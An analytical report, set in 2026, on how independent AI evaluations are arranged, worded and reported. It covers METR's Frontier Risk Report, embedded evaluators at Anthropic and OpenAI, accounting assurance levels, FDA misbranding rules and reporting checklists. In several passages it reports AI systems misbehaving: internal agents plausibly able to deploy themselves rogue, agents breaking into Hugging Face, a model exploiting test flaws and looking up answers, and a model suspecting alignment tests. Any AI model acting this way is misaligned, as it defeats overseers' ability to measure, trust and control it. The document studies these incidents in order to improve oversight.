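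METR lists further limits in a footnote to its summary. A company could withdraw for any reason, without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its private information. METR also writes that it depends on good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its choices. This was part of the reason it let companies withdraw privately. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

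Because companies could withdraw silently, METR's report is less reliable as a picture of the industry, though this doesn't weaken its findings about the companies that stayed. Suppose eight companies join such an exercise, two of them have alarming evidence, and one of those two withdraws. Readers would see alarming evidence at one company in seven, when the true figure was one in four, and they wouldn't know that an eighth company had taken part.

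METR described the report less cautiously when addressing supporters. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls it "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date", which may well be true. The *Progress Report* adds that the access allowed METR to state its conclusion without the caveats earlier projects had needed, but doesn't mention silent exit or the companies' redactions. Like developers, evaluators that depend on donations have an audience to impress, and this six-page update leaves out much the same things as a developer's sales page would.

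Others made the finding sound more alarming than it was. The introduction to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, claims that AI models "now have the means, the motive, and the opportunity" for minimal rogue deployments at all four companies. It omits METR's "plausibly" and uses "now" for a period that had ended two months before the recording. It does add that the models can't cause meaningful damage for now. Dropping a review's qualifications can exaggerate risk as well as safety, though most of the misreadings in earlier cases made a product seem safer than the review had found.

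### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside its offices with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised much the same. Both companies have since announced arrangements, but the terms are quite different.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, since a bank can't choose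 its examiner or end the examination.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within them. On paper this is narrower than its right to redact any non-public information from the 5 November assessment, but how much narrower depends on how broadly Anthropic reads the categories.

OpenAI began by publishing principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with its own subject. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and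 reward) and will set its own priorities within that run.

The table compares the Frontier Risk Report with three of the embedded arrangements. In all four, the evaluator writes the conclusions.

| Arrangement | Scope | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal AI agents at four companies over one month | Any of its non-public information, or its whole participation |
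| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Information in preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models subvert control; six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests of model alignment; six weeks | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

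OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. These terms improve on those METR had in June for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions.

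Under one of its conditions, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees' mistakes, but the company has least reason to confirm embarrassing remarks. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

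Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its contract in unusual detail. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and pays for the computing, but not for their work. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

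Transluce's staff will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish results only on released models. Someone who hears that Transluce tested unreleased models inside OpenAI could easily assume that its public conclusions cover them. Before starting the work, Transluce has told readers that its conclusions won't cover those models. It has also told them that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level access, which they would otherwise be likely to assume it had. METR did not publish a similar clarification about its 2023 work on GPT-4 until 2024.

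OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Allowing time to repair a flaw is standard practice in security, but during the delay customers may keep relying on a product without knowing about a problem the assessor has found. By the time the report appears, it may mainly describe a flaw that no longer exists, in a model OpenAI has already replaced.

Goodfire's project is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the work sounds closer to help with development than to outside review.

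Anthropic also has an agreement with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI and so gains when they trust it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough that it may well meet that standard, but the term "independent embedded evaluator" now covers both a consultancy investing alongside Anthropic and a nonprofit that refuses payment.

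Some early press coverage simplified these terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote in the headline that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That is a fair paraphrase of "no veto" if it refers to conclusions, but three weeks later METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's research without most of the best evidence for them. EconoTimes included Anthropic's power to require redactions in its first sentence, using only a dozen more words.

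### How much credit an evaluator's name should lend

Evaluators defend limited pilots mainly by arguing that testing finished models from outside is worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider can't examine those by prompting the model.

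Pilots also let evaluators learn what access they need and ask for it next time. METR had more editorial independence in the Frontier Risk Report than in its earlier work. But it wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that later ones should have clearer standards for disclosure. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

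Critics reply that when the public sees a respected assessor's name, it assumes the assessor had adequate access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes. She says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

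Von Arx's point about employees matters because staff can point out questions that evaluators have failed to ask. Without access to staff, an embedded assessment starts to resemble a review of the developer's own argument, in which the evaluator sees mostly what the company thought to provide. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

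Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, wrote on X that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but he was also its technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such access works. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of the promise but welcomes them as credible work that nobody forced OpenAI to commission.

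Both sides could be right, since the evaluators are mostly defending the research and the critics are objecting to the credit OpenAI may get for it. A six-week study of selected tests can be valuable without justifying the claim that "independent experts oversee our models". OpenAI didn't use those words, but the public heard Altman's promise of employee-level access two months before the contracts became public, and many people who heard it will never read Transluce's account of the access it got.

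More money for evaluators would not settle the dispute. METR relies mainly on donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, and takes only free access and computing credits from developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but donors can't give it access to AI companies. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

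Deeper access also doesn't make results easier to repeat. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out at a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Other researchers can partly make up for this by running their own tests on public models, but readers may have to rely on a single evaluator's word about a model that exists only inside one company.

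Members of the UK Parliament are now asking for a way to check METR's assessments. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

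Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. That distinction seems right. Transluce's full report will go to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation, so someone besides the evaluator will see the evidence, but the public would have more reason to trust a second reader the company had not appointed.

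## Graded wording in accounting and medical-device law, and whether readers notice it

METR, Apollo Research and other AI evaluators each choose their own words to tell readers how much to rely on a conclusion. Accountants have standard wording for this, and US law limits what sellers of medical devices may say about an official review. Researchers have tested the accountants' wording on readers, with mixed results.

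### Model sentences for one system

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants in many countries. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers reviews of almost anything except past financial accounts, from greenhouse gas figures to compliance with a law. It offers two levels of assurance.

To give reasonable assurance, a reviewer gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion. To give limited assurance, the reviewer does less work, accepts a higher risk, and says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error, meaning one large enough to affect readers' decisions. A limited review may rely more on asking staff questions, check fewer items, and test controls little or not at all.

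Accountants can also report without giving any assurance. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400, the accountant carries out a list of checks agreed with the client and reports the results. Readers draw their own conclusions.

Suppose Larkfield has a rule that its billing assistant may show a bill only to the patient it belongs to. An accountant could report on this in any of these ways:

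| Type of work | Model sentence | What a hospital can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, version 3.1 complied, in all material respects, with Larkfield's access rule from April to June." | The reviewer had enough evidence to consider a material breach in those months unlikely |
| Limited assurance | "Based on the work summarised above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that version 3.1 broke Larkfield's access rule in any material respect from April to June." | The reviewer did some meaningful work and noticed no material breach, but a fuller review might find one |
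| Agreed-upon procedures | "We sent version 3.1 the 200 agreed requests for another patient's bill. It refused 197 and disclosed part of a bill in answer to three." | What happened in those 200 attempts |

The hospital cannot learn from any of these sentences whether the bills are correct or how version 3.2 behaves. Only the agreed-upon procedures give it a number, which it can act on if it considers even one leaked bill unacceptable. With the other two sentences, it has to rely on the reviewer's judgment of what was material. But to use the agreed-upon procedures, the hospital also has to judge for itself whether those 200 requests were a good test.

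### How much "limited" can cover

The phrase "nothing has come to our attention" covers a wide range of work. According to the IAASB, limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance, and reviewers ordinarily can't quantify the level.

Invented figures show how wide that range could be. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of a serious flaw and the review covers the whole product. If the reviewer would catch 10% of serious flaws, a clean report lowers the chance to about 28%. If the reviewer would catch 90%, it falls to about 4%. The report's conclusion could be worded the same way in both cases.

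The IAASB tries to fix this by making reviewers describe their work. A limited assurance report must state that the reviewer did less than reasonable assurance requires and that the level of assurance is therefore "substantially lower". The summary of the work is typically more detailed than in a reasonable assurance report, and the reviewer may list usual procedures that they skipped. A hospital would therefore learn how thorough the review was from the summary, which people rarely quote.

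The two levels also describe only how much work the reviewer does within the agreed scope. If Larkfield blocks access to evidence the reviewer needs, the reviewer may have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. But if both sides agree beforehand to leave out the hospital's database, the reviewer can give a clean opinion on the rest. Before accepting, the reviewer must consider whether the work has a rational purpose, which gives some protection against an absurdly narrow scope. In the first Larkfield example, the review covered 40% of the possible serious flaws, so raising the detection rate within that scope from 50% to 95% would lower the chance of a flaw after a clean report only from about 26% to 21%.

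One report can give reasonable assurance on some figures and limited assurance on others. Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, noted that accountants were issuing such hybrid reports although US standards did not then address them. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) now includes one for a listed company. Hybrid reports are sensible when the evidence is stronger for some figures than for others, but a company can easily quote the higher level without saying which figures it applies to.

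### Rules on words, symbols and names

ISRS 4400 says that "we certify" and "we verify" may mislead readers because they imply assurance, and that even "test" is too vague unless the report explains what the accountant did. The accountant must state that further procedures might have revealed other matters, and that they make no claim about whether the chosen procedures were appropriate. Any summary in the report must state that reading it is no substitute for reading the full report.

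The accountant also doesn't have to be independent of the client for this kind of work, unless a law, contract or other rule requires it. The report must state whether any independence requirements applied. Larkfield could therefore be wrong to advertise its 200 requests as an "independent" test, even if an outside firm sent them all.

ISAE 3000 also covers seals and badges. Because readers can misunderstand a symbol on its own, reviewers should not use one unless a written report is readily available with it, for example through a link. A website could still display a badge, but shoppers could find out what the reviewer had checked.

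The general framework that the IAASB published with ISAE 3000 covers misuse of a reviewer's name. Under it, a reviewer who learns of such misuse tells the offender to stop and considers warning known readers or taking legal advice. The guidance is useful, but the framework is not a standard and sets no requirements. It also works only if the reviewer is willing to confront someone who may be a client.

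Reviewers who aren't accountants can use ISAE 3000 if they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as the profession's, so AI evaluators could adopt its wording. The HireVue case suggests what they would gain. HireVue's auditor relied mostly on conversations but gave a positive opinion, concluding that the company's assessments "work as advertised". Under ISAE 3000, heavy reliance on conversations is more typical of limited assurance. If the auditor had written that nothing had come to its attention, HireVue would have had a much less attractive statement to quote.

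### The medical-device rule

In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can often get it onto the market by notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. Approval is a separate, more demanding process in which the maker must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. A cleared device may well be safe, but the FDA has mainly compared it with an older one.

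A 1977 rule forbids sellers to blur this difference. Section 807.97 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, states that clearance is not official approval. If a seller gives the impression that going through this procedure makes a device officially approved, the claim is misleading and the device is "misbranded", which violates federal law. FDA registration only puts a company on the agency's list, and a companion rule, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, likewise forbids companies to present it as approval.

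These rules are aimed at sellers because sellers write the advertisements and profit from the exaggeration. The FDA's own phrase, "substantially equivalent," is accurate, and rewording the agency's letter wouldn't stop a company from printing "FDA approved" on a box. Misbranding is also a defect in the product's legal status, so the consequences fall on whoever markets it.

The test is the impression a seller creates, as it is in the FTC's law on deception. FDA's *Labeling Requirements Misbranding* lists false impressions of approval among the things that make a device misbranded. FDA guidance archived in 2008 explains that ambiguity, misdirection and silence about relevant facts can create a false impression. A company can therefore break the rule without using the word "approved" if it suggests approval in some other way. But the rule does little for a patient who reads "FDA cleared" and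 assumes it means "approved".

The FDA enforces the rules at least sometimes. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a law-firm note, discusses warning letters the agency sent to companies under both rules and advises device makers to check all their marketing materials and websites. The letters show that some companies were still breaking the main rule 45 years after it took effect. They don't show how many obey it, because companies that comply don't receive letters. There seem to be no published figures on compliance, so although the rule is a good model for how to write a ban, it is not yet evidence that such a ban works.

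### Do readers notice the level?

Most recent experiments on assurance wording use sustainability reports, in which companies describe matters such as their water use and emissions. In the United States, assurance of these reports is mostly voluntary, and companies usually buy the lower level. Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, cite figures showing that 66% of the S&P 500 companies with such reports had at least part of them assured for 2023, but fewer than 10% of large companies with reports chose reasonable assurance, the higher level.

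Bhaskar and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments. They recruited 117 MBA students to stand in for small investors and 110 auditors with an average of 8.7 years' experience. Each participant read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its target for saving water, then read an auditor's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance. Participants then rated on 11-point scales their confidence that the water figures were fairly stated, accurate and complete.

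The students noticed the difference and were less confident in the water figures after reading a limited assurance report, but their confidence fell by less than the auditors' did. The gap between the two levels was about 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations for auditors and 0.4 to 0.7 for students. These estimates are converted from the published test statistics and assume groups of equal size. Students and auditors were about equally confident with reasonable assurance (p = 0.665), but students were significantly more confident than auditors with limited assurance (p = 0.040).

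This result is a good test of disclaimers because the limited assurance report stated plainly that such a review is "substantially less in scope" than a full examination. Participants also had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue, and they received feedback on wrong answers. The students therefore knew they were reading the weaker kind of report and still trusted it more than the auditors did. However, every limited assurance report included the disclaimer, so the experiment can't show how much the disclaimer helped.

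The auditors' answers may also be a poor benchmark, because nobody knows how often the figures in such reports are wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves treat those answers as a description of what auditors think, not as the correct answer. They asked the auditors to imagine that their own firm had done the work, which might have made the auditors more careful. The main evidence that the gap is wider for limited assurance is only a one-tailed test with p = 0.042, or about 0.08 in an ordinary two-tailed test.

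Another experiment, reported in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level on nonprofessional investors’ judgments* (Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues, 2023), involved 436 US investors. When the sustainability assurance report was separate from the financial one, participants found the information more credible and were more willing to invest with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance, which is the higher level. When a single report combined the two, the level made no difference.

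An experiment in Egypt, *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026), appears to support the standard wording. Business students read about a fictional renewable energy company and reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance. The effect size, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when an audit firm gave the assurance and about 0.4 when another kind of firm did.

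But those results come from only 48 of the 87 participants. The researchers excluded the other 39 (45%) because they had not correctly identified the level of assurance, even though the materials had explained the levels beforehand. These exclusions are the study's most important result on whether readers notice the wording. With so few participants, the true share who fail to identify the level could plausibly be from 35% to 55%, and some of the 48 may have guessed correctly.

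### Why the experiments disagree

The findings probably conflict partly because participants had different amounts of help. The Egyptian students read an explanation of the levels and then saw a report at each level, always with limited assurance first, so the second report could have looked stronger just because it followed a weaker one. Bhaskar's students each saw only one report, but its disclaimer compared it with a fuller examination, and the questions made them pay attention.

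Dilla's participants also saw only one level each, and without a comparison the names of the levels don't help much. In everyday English, "reasonable" is mild praise, and a reader could easily take "limited assurance" to mean a firm conclusion about a limited subject. The longer summary of work in many limited assurance reports might also make the review seem more thorough. These explanations are speculative, but Dilla and colleagues also suspect that slight changes in wording can make limited assurance seem like the higher level.

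Bhaskar and colleagues also corrected confused participants' mistakes, while the Egyptian researchers excluded participants who made mistakes. Outside an experiment, nobody corrects a hospital manager who misunderstands Larkfield's report, and that manager still takes part in the decision to buy.

According to the Egyptian study, Hoang and Trotman found in 2021 that investors valued a company more highly with reasonable assurance than with limited assurance, but not when the researchers had prompted them to assess its financial and non-financial performance separately. All of these experiments concern investors, so lenders or hospital software buyers might react differently.

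### Longer reports and experience

Accountants have also tried adding explanations to ordinary audit reports. Bhaskar and colleagues summarise the research. In 1987, Houghton found that accountants and private shareholders understood the phrase "true and fair view" differently. Later studies found that auditors and investors had come to agree on what the wording meant, but still disagreed about how much work an auditor must do before giving a clean opinion. One of these studies, by Gold, Gronewold and Pott in 2012, examined whether the explanations in the international audit report mattered.

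The explanations therefore closed only part of the expectation gap. Hospital staff might understand every word of Larkfield's limited assurance report and still think the reviewer did far more work than they did. A sentence such as "we read 25 of 9,000 conversations and did not connect to the database" would address that mistake more directly than another definition of "limited".

Experience may help readers close the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a 2022 study suggesting that the gap for ordinary audits has narrowed over time, and the students in their own experiment had no significant gap with reasonable assurance. But investors have been reading audit opinions for generations, and readers of AI evaluations would have no such experience with graded wording. If AI evaluators adopted it now, the early results would probably look more like those for limited assurance.

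### When a rule on promotion is needed

Standard wording is most useful to readers who have the report open and know the scale. A hospital comparing two suppliers could see at once that one has reasonable assurance and the other limited, even if it overestimates the second. The experiments suggest an easy improvement: print the scale next to the conclusion, with wording such as "This is the lower of two levels. At the higher level, we would also have tested the database." No experiment has tested exactly this, but participants did better when they had something to compare the report with.

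Careful wording in a report doesn't reach people who see only the sales page. If Larkfield writes "independently assured" there, its customers don't learn the level of assurance or read the summary of work. The accountants' rules on symbols and names help only if customers follow the link or the reviewer objects. When a seller can replace careful wording with a short phrase that has a stronger everyday meaning, such as "approved", a separate rule needs to cover what the seller says.

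If the FTC challenged Larkfield's sales page under general consumer law, it might need a survey to show what hospitals took the claim to mean. Section 807.97 spares the FDA part of that work because it defines an impression of approval based on clearance as misleading. The FDA still has to show that the seller created the impression, but the seller can't argue that informed buyers know the difference.

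Unlike most reviewers, the FDA can also act against companies that misdescribe the results of its device reviews. METR can only publish a correction. A rule like this for AI products would therefore need a regulator to enforce it.

It would also need settled terms. The FDA can stop a company from calling a cleared device approved because "cleared" and "approved" refer to two different procedures, each with its own requirements. "Evaluated", "audited" and "assured" have no fixed meanings in AI, so a regulator would have to decide what each one requires before it could say that a developer had used the wrong one.

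## Reporting checklists and what AI evaluation reports leave out

Even if a regulator defined "evaluated", readers would still need reports that explain what the evaluators did. Since 2025, researchers, OpenAI and several governments have published checklists of what an AI evaluation report should contain. Some of the researchers compared published reports with their checklists and found that the reports usually describe the test but leave out much of what a reader needs to judge the result.

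### Audit cards

An audit card is a structured summary of how an evaluation came about and what its results depend on. It can be a separate document or part of a system card. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) based the template in *Audit Cards* on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with 10 experts. Throughout the card, they ask evaluators to justify their choices, state their assumptions, and acknowledge the limitations of their findings. The card also covers six features of the evaluation.

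To see how much of this evaluators already disclose, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. A report scored 0 on a feature if it gave no information, 1 if it gave minimal information and 2 if it was comprehensive.

| Feature | What the report should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the evaluators tested, for what purpose, and what would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
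| Method | How the test worked and what its scores mean | 1.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | How far they could see into the system, and how much time, computing and money they had | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | Who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

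Among the principles, reports did best on limitations (1.30) and worst on assumptions (0.56).

No report scored 2 on access or integrity. Only three scored above 0 on integrity, and all three were developers' own documents. The details they gave tended to concern people hired to provide human scores for comparison, not the evaluators. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) all scored 0 on integrity. This gap is surprising because who chose the evaluator, and on what terms, matters most when the evaluator is supposed to be independent.

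None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings obsolete. Staufer and colleagues suggest substantial fine-tuning, changed components or a new use as possible triggers. Larkfield's testers could have written that their result would no longer apply once the company connected the assistant to another database.

The scores measure how thoroughly a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. A report gets full marks for review if it says that nobody reviewed the work and explains why, but no marks if it leaves out an excellent review that did take place. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model averaged 0.22, which doesn't show that DeepSeek tested the model badly. The averages for four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company's name is a poor guide to how much its next report will disclose.

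Most evaluators who did not report what access they had were breaking no rule. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, voluntary norms and company policies. Only eight called for disclosure of matters such as conflicts of interest, and only two called for evaluators to disclose their access and resources.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed checklist for one kind of test. Its 28 criteria cover how to report benchmarks of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.) Most of the criteria are technical. A report should give the number of questions, identify who or what graded the answers and the exact version of the model, and list the safeguards that were on. It should also compare the model's score with that of human experts or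 give a reason for leaving the comparison out.

The criteria on interpretation are the most useful for preventing misreading. A developer should state what it concluded about the model's risk, which evidence led to that conclusion, and what results would have changed it. It should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among the staff.

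Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to assess reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, but only eight were met fully by any. No report met the other seven even partly. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

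The companies' reports left out different things. For a test of practical virology, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. For any single benchmark, Google's report met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria, even counting partial matches, and the other two companies' reports met at most 11. Each company could improve its reports considerably by including the kinds of information the others already provide.

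Two of the omissions could have changed a reader's view of the risk. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than they were. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. (The comparison is rough, because on one test the humans had faced a harder version.)

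The other omission was a warning about the format of the same virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI did state which format it used, and it broke no rule, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

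Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available, so less forthcoming developers would probably have done worse. But all three reports came out before STREAM, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. They had also helped write the checklist and had to make subjective judgements, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

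### Evaluation Cards

Because checklists do little good if nobody fills them in, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues built software that collects published results and fills in as much of a standard card as it can (*Evaluation Cards*, 2026). By June 2026, the software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the results. The most common omissions were the maximum length of the model's answers and the temperature, which controls how random they are. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. The typical benchmark's documentation filled the equivalent of only three of the card's 28 fields.

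For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could rarely check a developer's score against anyone else's. Ghosh and colleagues compared 181 groups of results from more than one organisation and found differences above their 5% threshold in 52% of them. These gaps could come from a different harness or temperature rather than a false score, but readers can't tell without the settings.

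These figures cover all kinds of published scores, including many from leaderboards, not just safety evaluations. They may also overstate the gaps. If a developer gave the temperature in a PDF but the software collected only the score, the temperature would count as missing, which could partly explain the figure of exactly zero for developers.

### Stating which claim a test supports

OpenAI's advice deals with a different problem, that the same score can support one claim and not another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), from 29 May, asks evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim their test supports:

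- To estimate what a model can do, evaluators should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for each, and fix the choice of harnesses in advance.
- To test safeguards, they should try the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could afford.

Testing every model in the same way may allow a fair comparison but still underestimate what each model could do. A report should therefore describe the model, its settings, the harness, any safeguards, the number of attempts, the time and the cost.

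UK AISI tested models on simulated computer networks and raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score should not be called "a measured capability ceiling". OpenAI's August claim of an upper bound for GPT-5.6 didn't meet that standard.

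The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose a model breaks into a network in one out of 50 attempts, at $20 per attempt. An attacker would pay only about $1,000 per break-in on average, even though a 2% success rate sounds reassuring.

Evaluators should also explain how they checked whether the score was genuine. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours. Models can also look up answers. In one set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found a solution online and one in which o3 had.

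Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it doesn't hide its abilities. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, which makes the result harder to interpret. A report that left out this second finding would overstate the evidence.

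OpenAI's advice is good, but the company didn't fully follow it the next month. The playbook says readers should be able to see how much an estimate depends on how cheating is treated, but OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol didn't show this. The playbook is for evaluators, so it puts no duty on a developer that summarises their report. Its recommendations also don't include disclosing who chose the evaluators or whether the developer could block their conclusions.

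### Guidance from governments

NIST's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers benchmarks that are run and scored automatically. According to NIST's announcement of 30 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. One of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

Some comments on the draft concerned what a benchmark score leaves out. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective, because accuracy alone isn't enough. Larkfield's assistant could give the right payment date 95% of the time and still give the same patient different dates on different days. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge that people without technical training also use evaluation results, for example in certification and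 insurance.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. It has since turned to another kind of test, which measures uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, invites comments on a draft about these tests until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.)

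The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that study AI evaluation. Its ten members include the United States, the UK, Japan and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, gives outside evaluators practical instructions for automated tests. They should record the model's version and the company serving it, because the same model can perform differently on different companies' servers. They should also keep the questions they use to improve their prompts separate from the questions they report results on.

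The document explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of AI agents, which make up much of the work that METR and Apollo Research do. The network may cover these subjects later, and starting with the simplest tests is reasonable. The document advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, which limits the claims they can make afterwards. But in most of the cases so far, the test result was accurate and people misinterpreted it, and the document gives evaluators little help with interpretation.

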